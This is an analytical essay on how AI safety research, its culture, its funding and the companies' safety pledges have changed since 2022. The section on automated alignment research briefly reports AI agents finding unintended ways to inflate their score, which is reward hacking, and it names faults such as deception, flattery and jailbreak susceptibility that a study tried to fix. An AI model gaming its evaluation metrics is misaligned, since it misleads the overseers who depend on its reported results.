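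The episode is better evidence for diversification than for the judgment Hendrycks and Woodside drew from it. The word "obviously" reflected how things looked in 2022, when reinforcement learning was out of favor. A community that had abandoned it for the same reason would have had to rebuild its expertise two years later. People had reason to be unsure in both 2016 and 2022, and both times a mixture of approaches would have served them better than the current favorite.

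Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, use a model to show that a group whose members all take the best current action is slower to notice when conditions have changed. Fast communication makes this worse, because everyone quickly finds the same best action. A few people who keep working on the second-best option will be the first to see it improve. The leading method in AI may change within a few years, so the case for spreading effort is stronger than it would be in a fixed choice between two methods.

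### How varied the research is now

AI research became narrower as it grew. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* summarizes a 2020 study that identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million scientific articles and measured how many topics they covered. Variety increased from the late 2000s, stopped growing in the mid-2010s, and then began to fall by some measures. Research concentrated on a few influential topics related to deep learning even as the number of papers grew quickly, with 60 percent of the AI papers appearing after 2018.

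Companies published on a narrower range of topics than universities, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of papers. Some of the most prestigious universities, including MIT and Stanford, had a similarly narrow range. The OECD essay concedes that concentration may have saved effort that would have gone into dead ends. The later success of deep learning makes this more plausible for capabilities. Concentration is riskier for safety, because a weakness in the dominant method would affect most systems in use at once.

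There is less evidence about safety research, and the number of techniques would be a poor measure of its variety. A company that divides its staff equally among the three cheap training techniques in Dung and Mai's comparison is little more diversified than if it worked on only one, because the three share many weaknesses. An additional researcher would add more by working on a technique that fails for different reasons.

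Researchers still disagree about what is worth pursuing, which is a hopeful sign. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" with a sparse autoencoder only months after Google DeepMind had given the method lower priority. That decision may have been sensible for DeepMind, which had other projects to staff, but the field benefited because OpenAI had chosen differently.

Hendrycks's later criticism of mechanistic interpretability does not contradict the advice he and Woodside gave in 2022, because they never asked the community to support every approach. But their advice also applies to confident critics. A funder who agrees with Hendrycks that interpretability is overvalued could move much of its money elsewhere and still fund a few good teams working on it, which would cost little if he is right.

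## Incentives and norms in AI research since 2022

In the fifth step of their 2022 argument, Hendrycks and Woodside recommend working on many contributing factors, including diffuse ones such as incentives and norms. Both have changed a great deal since. Researchers and company leaders now talk openly about catastrophic risk, which was awkward in 2022. But the leading companies have also come under more pressure to move fast and have weakened some of their own safety pledges.

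### The diagnosis of 2022

In the third post, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at questions about safety and that most top researchers had little sympathy for it. They added that anyone who immediately raised existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, could expect to be penalized socially and might even set the cause back. They took this as a sign of a deficient safety culture and quoted Leveson's view that safety culture is the most important factor to fix.

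They didn't think money would solve the problem, because top researchers mostly care more about interesting problems than high salaries. In 2022 Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three pioneers of deep learning, all still held academic positions, although companies would surely have paid more for their time. Complaints about the dangers of their work also rarely move top researchers, especially when the critics have contributed little to the field.

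The post lists eight causes of the neglect of safety:

| Cause | How it works |
|---|---|
| Corporate | Shareholders want quick returns, but safety features may take a long time to pay off. |
| Temperamental | Many researchers are optimistic about technology and dislike discussing risks. |
| Political | Safety seems to compete with more popular causes, such as climate change. |
| Technical background | Safety problems lie outside many researchers' skills and training. |
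| Socioeconomic distance | Researchers who live in a technology bubble may undervalue the wider world's concerns. |
| Tail risks | People tend to neglect unlikely disasters, however large. |
| Respectability | Talk of human-level AI lacks prestige and reminds people of others with strange ideas. |
| Temporal | Future risks and future people get little attention. |

Of the eight causes, only the corporate one concerns a company's income, while the rest concern what people believe, know or feel comfortable discussing. This emphasis suits a field of independent academics better than one in which a few companies build most of the leading models.

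### Interesting problems first

Hendrycks and Woodside advised against trying to make safety a community norm right away. They argued that researchers first had to accept the arguments about risk and have concrete tasks that wouldn't endanger their careers. Their post therefore recommended well-defined problems with metrics, along with funding, workshops and prizes. Norms could follow once people knew what safety research looked like and found it easy to do.

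Hendrycks and Woodside expected research on reliability to improve the culture more at that stage than research on teaching machines human values, because people who build highly reliable systems get used to thinking about rare failures. They also wanted public outreach, but not so extreme that it turned researchers against safety.

For organizations, they listed five habits that safety researchers associate with high reliability organizations:

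- *Preoccupation with failure*: people look for failures that nobody has seen yet, especially extreme ones.
- *Reluctance to simplify*: they distrust neat explanations of what went wrong.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: they watch the running system closely for unexpected behavior.
- *Commitment to resilience*: they adapt quickly and try new ideas when something surprises them.
- *Under-specified structures*: information can travel throughout the organization instead of only up a fixed chain of command.

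These habits are specific enough to check. For example, Anthropic lapsed in sensitivity to operations when it did not watch its cybersecurity tests live, but it showed preoccupation with failure when it later searched past runs.

### What researchers believed

Most AI researchers surveyed in 2022 wanted society to give safety research higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents said how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". In 2016, 49 percent of 167 respondents wanted it prioritized more. The share was 68 percent of 263 respondents in the summer of 2022 and 70 percent of 1,329 in October 2023.

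If these were random samples, the margin of error on the change from 2022 to 2023 would be about six percentage points, so opinion may not have changed. The answers were also relative to the current amount of safety research. If that amount grew between the surveys, a researcher who gave the same answer both times wanted more safety research in total the second time. The survey defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI, so support for it doesn't imply a fear of extinction.

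Researchers disagreed sharply about the risk of human extinction from AI. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, while 25 percent put the chance at zero. By October 2023, the share who gave at least 10 percent had fallen to 38 percent and the average estimate had dropped from 14 to 9 percent, though the median stayed at 5 percent.

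These samples cover conference authors in general, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside were writing about the few most influential people in the field. Seniority had little effect on the answers in 2023, but that doesn't show what this small group thought.

Other survey answers fit the diagnosis better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a safety problem in which a highly advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. And 55 percent attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59 percent in 2022. So a researcher could favor more safety work but leave it to others,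 and still think public concern rests mostly on misunderstanding.

A larger survey found that extinction is rarely a researcher's main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk makes up at most 12 percent of answers even when combined with alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment.

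The results of the two surveys are compatible. Someone can believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Asking people for their greatest worry doesn't measure how many take a lesser worry seriously. Both results also depend on who chose to answer, and fewer than one in ten of the people O'Donovan's team invited did.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Some respondents have also objected, including Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains of "baseless speculation about human extinction" that lacks any stated mechanism. This criticism weakens the extinction estimates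 more than the trend in support for safety research, because measuring that support doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

Surveys indicate that most AI researchers want more safety research and that a large minority consider an extreme disaster a real possibility. Scher and colleagues overstate these findings when they describe a broad consensus in the field that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. The trend data are also getting old. In July 2025, Grace commented on *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon, but the paper she and her colleagues published that October includes no data after 2023.

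### What the shocks of 2023 changed

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many people outside the field were using a language model for the first time. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio began to give similar warnings and that year put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. Both said that the progress of language models had changed their minds.

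Later that month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, but only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

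The dates don't suggest that these shocks persuaded researchers to support safety research. Support rose by 19 percentage points before ChatGPT was released. The 2022 posts can't explain that increase, because the summer survey began only about a month after the first of them. Earlier safety work may have caused it, or researchers may have been reacting to steady progress in AI. After the shocks, support hardly changed, and estimates of the likelihood of extreme disaster fell.

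The shocks seem to have had a larger effect on what people were willing to say in public. This could happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 100 researchers are privately worried. One will speak up after one other person has, another after two others have, and so on up to someone who waits for 100. All stay silent because none is willing to go first. Then an eminent outsider speaks, and the least cautious researcher joins in. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the next researcher to join, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

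This model fits the evidence, but it remains a guess because the surveys measured researchers' opinions, not their willingness to voice them. If it is right, slow work and sudden shocks depend on each other. Hinton's warning would not have started this chain if hardly anyone in the field had been worried, and without a trigger, researchers might have kept their worry private for years.

Slow work also helped more visibly. Hendrycks had co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, so an organization with the right contacts already existed when well-known people became willing to sign a public statement. The center probably wasn't essential, since the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had already collected thousands of signatures in March 2023 for a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

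There is less evidence that the prizes and workshops changed minds. The surveys don't compare participants with similar researchers who didn't take part, so they can't establish whether either had an effect. The conversion of Hinton and Bengio supports the advice to win over leading researchers, but they changed their minds because of the technology.

The warning that outreach could backfire also has some support, since some researchers may see louder warnings as hype. In O'Donovan's survey, 5.1 percent of researchers named hype as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. Those who didn't consider human-level AI inevitable were about five times as likely to name hype as those who did.

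### Company ratings and withdrawn pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed evidence from before June 3, 2026, and averaged their grades. The index uses American school grades, in which A is the best and F means failure:

| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
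| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Meta had improved since the previous edition, in December 2025, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had declined. The leading companies look somewhat better than they did in the first edition. According to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic received a C in that edition, and five other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, received a D+ or lower. But the panel and the indicators have changed since then, so small differences in grades mean little.

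The seven reviewers aren't neutral, either. Russell has argued for strict controls on AI for years, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The reviewers grade companies against an absolute standard, and a panel less worried about extinction might have given higher grades.

The companies' own documents are firmer evidence than the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

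Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models. So the norms that companies followed when the stakes were lower have not held up well, even as their leaders have become more willing to discuss human extinction.

### Why a careful company may lose

In a comment on the third post, a reader raised the main objection to safety culture and asked who would enforce it. If one company adopts a strong safety culture and its rivals don't, the rivals can spend more on capabilities and overtake it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that a lack of regulation puts companies in "a race to the bottom".

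In a simple example, two equally strong companies each earn 10 if they both test their models carefully. A company that skips the tests releases its model sooner and takes 3 from a careful rival. But every untested release also costs each company 2, for instance by causing accidents that frighten customers.

| | B is careful | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 11 |
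| A skips the tests | A earns 11, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A and B each earn 1 more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and earn 6 each, although they would each earn 10 if both ran them.

Safety culture can still make a difference. If A's leaders care about safety enough to give up 1, they will test whatever B does. But if skipping the tests takes 6 from a careful rival instead of 3, the gain from skipping them rises from 1 to 4, and the same leaders may give in. The objection that safety culture can't survive competition is therefore too strong, since a culture can survive when that gain is small enough. ChatGPT made talk of AI risk more respectable, but it also increased the gain from skipping the tests by showing how large the market was.

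The usual reply is that a rule can bind all competitors at once. In the example, an expected fine of more than 1 makes testing the better choice for both companies. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine itself has to be more than 2. If the fine applies only to A, A earns 5 while B earns 11, so A has good reason to oppose that rule even if it would welcome one that covered both.

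This is close to the position several companies took in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. But they called for a pause only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop simultaneously under identical, verifiable terms. No company has promised to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause. Companies may sincerely want such an agreement, but they may also lose nothing by calling for one they consider unlikely.

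### Rules, whistleblowers and computing power

AI developers now face some binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026.

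The California and European laws create very different incentives. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Europe's is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could face a penalty of up to $300 million in Europe. California also leaves much of the content of a safety framework to the company, which can weaken its promises if it publishes and explains the change.

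Governments can also act against a single company without warning. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after its release, citing national security. Such an order gives companies less reason to invest in safety than a known rule would, because they can't tell in advance which precautions would be enough to avoid it.

Employees are often the first to know that a company is ignoring its own rules. Hendrycks and Woodside listed retaliation against whistleblowers among the factors that make accidents more likely. California's law now forbids large AI developers to punish staff who report a serious danger to the public. In 2024 OpenAI dropped agreements that had threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company. Meta has a reasonable written policy, but according to Future of Life Institute, the company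 undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no clear whistleblowing channel.

The computing power a company gives its safety teams is a good test of its stated commitment to safety, because those teams compete for it with teams whose work brings in revenue. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team after both of its leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised amount.

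A company that promises safety research a fixed amount of computing power could keep its promise and still end up giving safety a small share. If the company's total computing power quadrupled, an amount that was once 20 percent of the total would be only 5 percent. A promise of a percentage of each year's total would be stronger, and outsiders could check it if companies published the figures. The Future of Life Institute's index has no separate indicator for safety's share of computing power.

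### Proposals to limit superintelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Jakub Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argued more broadly for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

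The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would give up on superintelligence entirely if building it meant that people lost control of what happens to them. They added that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

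Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with other companies, but he thought the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

The definition of perplexity shows why. If p is the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

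perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Better prediction lowers perplexity. But a company can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

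The exchange is good evidence that norms of discussion have changed. In 2022 a researcher risked ridicule for mentioning superintelligence, and four years later two rival companies were debating in public how to limit it. Kaplan published figures that a company might have kept secret and criticized the measure without rejecting the idea of limits. The exchange is much weaker evidence that conduct has changed, because neither company had agreed to a specific limit or to an outside body that could enforce one. Earlier in 2026, companies had weakened pause pledges, which were more definite commitments.

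## The size and composition of the safety field

Hendrycks and Woodside also listed the size of the safety community among the diffuse factors worth improving. They valued growth because people outlast methods and can train other people. If a field grows by 20 percent a year because its members recruit newcomers, one extra researcher in 2009 becomes almost 11 by 2022. The benefit is much smaller if growth comes mostly from outside events, such as the release of ChatGPT, which would have attracted newcomers without that extra researcher.

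Hendrycks went through the papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference by hand and judged that about 2 percent concerned safety. He and Woodside wanted safety to make up more than 30 percent of machine learning research as a whole.

### Counting the people

Two forum posts by the same writer estimate how many people work on AI safety. The first, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers in 2022. The writer listed organizations and estimated how many of their staff worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI, counting two half-time researchers as one. The writer found about 80 more technical researchers, included in the 300, by looking up everyone outside those organizations who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum. One reader checked the non-technical list and thought a count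 of about 55 was more accurate than the original 93, partly because some of the research centers worked mainly on other subjects.

The update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), found about 1,100 people.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

These growth rates are rough. The second count dropped the category for people outside the listed organizations, which makes growth look slower. It also lists one organization twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. A researcher at a Cambridge center listed as having 25 people commented that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. The post gives a lower growth rate for technical staff, 21 percent a year, but the calculation seems to treat each organization as if it had always had its current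 staff, so it misses any growth within organizations.

The posts' most serious omission is probably people who study safety in ordinary university departments and don't call themselves safety researchers. An academic who works on technical safety made this point in a comment on the 2025 post and expected the undercount to exceed the overcount. The posts in effect estimate the number of people at safety organizations, which is smaller than the number in the field.

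### Safety's share of AI research

Conference papers include work by some of the people whom the head counts miss. One count covers every paper accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the leading machine learning conferences. It used a language model to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on the title and abstract.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
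|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of accepted papers grew about two and a half times and the number of safety papers more than fifteenfold, while the staff of safety organizations less than tripled. Most of the new safety papers seem to come from outside these organizations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Some of the increase may also come from authors describing similar work as safety research, since they had more reason to mention safety in an abstract as it became more respectable.

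Other measures give quite different shares. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition and a much larger collection of articles in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It estimates that safety research quadrupled between 2018 and 2023 but was still only about 2 percent of AI research, because the rest was growing too. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. These shares can't be compared directly, because they are based on different kinds of paper and different totals. But the conference count applies one definition throughout, so it is fairly good evidence that safety's share has grown. By that count, the share is still far below the 30 percent that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted.

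### Whether larger fields progress faster

The 2022 head count came with a forecast that output would grow in proportion to the number of researchers. It relied on Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unequally people publish:

number of people who publish X posts = C / Xⁿ

Here C is the number of people who publish one post, and n sets how quickly the number of people falls as the post count rises. Six months of Alignment Forum data fitted C = 80 and n = 2.3, so about 80 people had one post, 16 had two and 6 had three. Doubling C doubles every group, including the most productive one, and therefore doubles the total number of posts. This assumes that newcomers are as varied in talent as the people already there. The forecast also covers only posts, and the writer warned that more posts need not mean faster progress.

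Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, give a reason to take that warning seriously. They analyzed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects and found that the leading papers change less in years when a subject publishes more. They also used a disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on:

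D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6 and B and R are both 2, then D = 0.4. A positive score means the paper tended to replace earlier work, and a negative score means the paper tended to draw attention to that work.

| Papers published in the subject that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
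|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with a positive score | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share that reach the level of the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

The ranking of the 50 most cited papers also changed less from year to year as fields grew. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Papers that reached the top 0.1 percent typically took about nine years to do so in small fields and less than a year in the largest, but a new paper in the largest fields was less likely to reach it at all.

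Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to famous papers, so authors stay close to those papers. Second, new ideas that arrive too quickly keep each other from spreading. Similarly, grains dropped slowly onto a sandpile can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall too fast, many small avalanches interrupt each other and none spreads far.

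Chu and Evans's data can't establish that size is the cause. Fields usually grow as they age, and a young field may explore several directions until it finds a productive set of ideas, which then attracts more people. Chu and Evans discuss this explanation in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* and find that size matters even after allowing for time. A stable list of leading papers doesn't prove stagnation either. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and they concede that few people would call that field stagnant.

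Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to share at least one reference with any given paper, which moves the later paper from F to B. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) shows that this lowers index scores over time even if research has not changed. Since the largest fields tend to be recent ones, some of the decline in the table may be an artifact of longer reference lists. The ranking of the 50 leading papers is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on the index.

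### Small teams and large ones

If large fields are slow to change, funders might try to keep the teams inside them small. The best-known support is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams scored higher on the disruption index, while large teams mostly developed existing ideas.

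An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), found that a single author was as likely as a team of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 percent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained when the researchers compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for the subject of each paper.

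Petersen and colleagues found a much smaller effect that reversed for teams of eight or more. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that critics had counted only the first five years of citations, although work by small teams takes longer to be noticed. When they counted citations over ten years or more, the advantage of small teams returned.

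Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much such choices matter by running 320 versions of the analysis. Only 69 percent clearly favored small teams, but 58 of the 60 versions they considered most defensible did. Even so, the average effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The gap between a typical author and one at the edge of the top tenth was about 30 percent of a standard deviation. Who is on a team appears to matter much more than its size.

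### What applies to AI safety

Researchers publish about 1,000 AI safety papers a year by the conference count. This is at the small end of Chu and Evans's range of field sizes, where new work can still displace old work fairly easily. ETO's broad definition gives an average of 7,500 articles a year, and Chu and Evans's results would predict noticeably more crowding in a field of that size. Safety papers also compete for attention with the roughly 11,000 other papers accepted at the same conferences in 2026, so a good safety idea can be overlooked even though its own specialty is small.

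The findings about teams are harder to apply. The data on papers cover only journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. Computing was also one of the few areas where Wu and colleagues did not consistently find the pattern. They also found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, which might be because reviewers are cautious or because applicants promise predictable results to please them. A safety funder who wants new ideas would probably do better to let grantees change their plans than to insist on small teams.

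### Who is in the field

A reader of the 2022 head count mentioned Price's law, another rule of thumb, which holds that the square root of a field's members produce half of its work. For 1,100 people, that would be about 33. If the rule is even roughly right, the field's output depends heavily on who those 33 are, and adding a hundred average researchers could achieve less than recruiting one exceptional person.

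Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to win over top AI researchers because they expected a very small group to direct work on the most advanced systems. Hinton and Bengio have since become prominent advocates for AI safety, but neither decides what a leading company trains. Research leaders such as Pachocki at OpenAI and Kaplan at Anthropic do make such decisions, and both have now discussed limits on AI in public. This is closer to what Hendrycks and Woodside hoped for, although the decisions also depend on the companies' finances.

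Companies are well represented in safety research too. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference papers on safety since 2019, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, the most of any organization outside the companies. This is some evidence that a field can grow by training people.

Charitable funding is much more concentrated. Open Philanthropy is thanked in 120 safety papers, and no other charitable funder is thanked in more than about 10. A change in Open Philanthropy's strategy could therefore affect many groups at once, even if they pursue different approaches.

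Hendrycks and Woodside particularly wanted support from leading researchers in China. According to ETO, authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 12 percent of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and to 18 percent of the most cited ones. The figures for American institutions were 30 and 44 percent. Chinese authors were less common in safety than in AI research overall. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the true Chinese share is probably higher.

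The 2025 head count lists only one research group at a Chinese university among its 70 technical entries, and a reader suggested looking first at Chinese institutes for people the count had missed. It also lists two new Chinese governance bodies, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (founded in 2024) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (2025). Chinese institutions are taking up the subject, but these figures don't show that outreach from abroad was the reason.

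### When AI systems do the research

Hendrycks and Woodside briefly considered a future in which human ingenuity matters less and safety depends on "banal factors" such as computing power, data and engineering. They thought it unlikely, but part of it had happened by 2026.

In April, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* described an experiment on how a weak AI model can train a stronger one, which stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

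(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full ability − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80, a student that reaches 70 has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, with separate workspaces and a shared forum. They recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

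The comparison favors the agents, which worked about seven times as many hours. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. Anthropic also had not anticipated, and did not want, some of the ways the agents found to raise the score. The impressive score was on two small models, and the results vanished in production, according to The Decoder's headline, so the company did not yet have a method it could use.

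A second study, in August, dealt with more practical problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. Privacy violations, for example, had three such tests (Anthropic, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026).

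The best methods reduced all ten faults and left the models' general abilities largely intact. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and the researchers' methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

Picking the best of many attempts can make a method look better than it is. If 100 useless methods differ only by chance, the luckiest typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by checking the winners on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over, which makes this result more convincing than the one from April.

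Both studies chose problems where a computer can grade the answer. Much of safety research can't be graded this way, and Chen and colleagues set aside tasks such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. On those tasks, an automated researcher could make mistakes that nobody notices. Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measurements. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight to try methods and two to decide what to measure. Even if agents could try the methods instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it would be at most five times as fast.

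Head counts mean less under these conditions. If the 600 technical researchers of 2025 each work 2,000 hours a year, that is 1.2 million hours. At $22 an hour, the same number of agent hours would cost about $26 million. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, and experiments on large models would cost far more. But at prices like these, a safety team's budget for chips may limit its output more than the number of people it can hire. Outsiders could afford to repeat experiments like those of April and August, but only the companies can run them on their unreleased models.

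Automation also speeds up the capabilities work that safety research has to keep pace with. METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's internal work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Capabilities research will gain more than safety research from the same agents if a computer can grade more of its tasks. Mowshowitz also reports in *AI #194* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Running more copies of such a model would not correct this weakness, so safety teams still need people who can tell when an automated researcher's work is poor.

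## How networks and research communities react to intervention

The parts of an adaptive system may work around an intervention, as the Argentine bachelors did, so even a better training method or a larger safety community can help less than expected. Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essay is mainly about this problem. In one of his examples, a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new roads attract new drivers and traffic gets worse.

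How much of an intervention's benefit is lost depends on how strongly people react to it. Suppose a trip to work takes 10 minutes on an empty road, plus a delay proportional to the number of drivers per lane. With 30,000 drivers the delay is 30 minutes, so the trip takes 40. Doubling the number of lanes would cut it to 25 minutes if nobody reacted. If the faster trip attracts 10,000 more drivers, it takes 30 minutes, so the reaction cancels a third of the gain. For the trip to take longer than 40 minutes, something else has to change too. For example, bus passengers might switch to cars, and the bus company might then cut its service, which would push still more people into cars.

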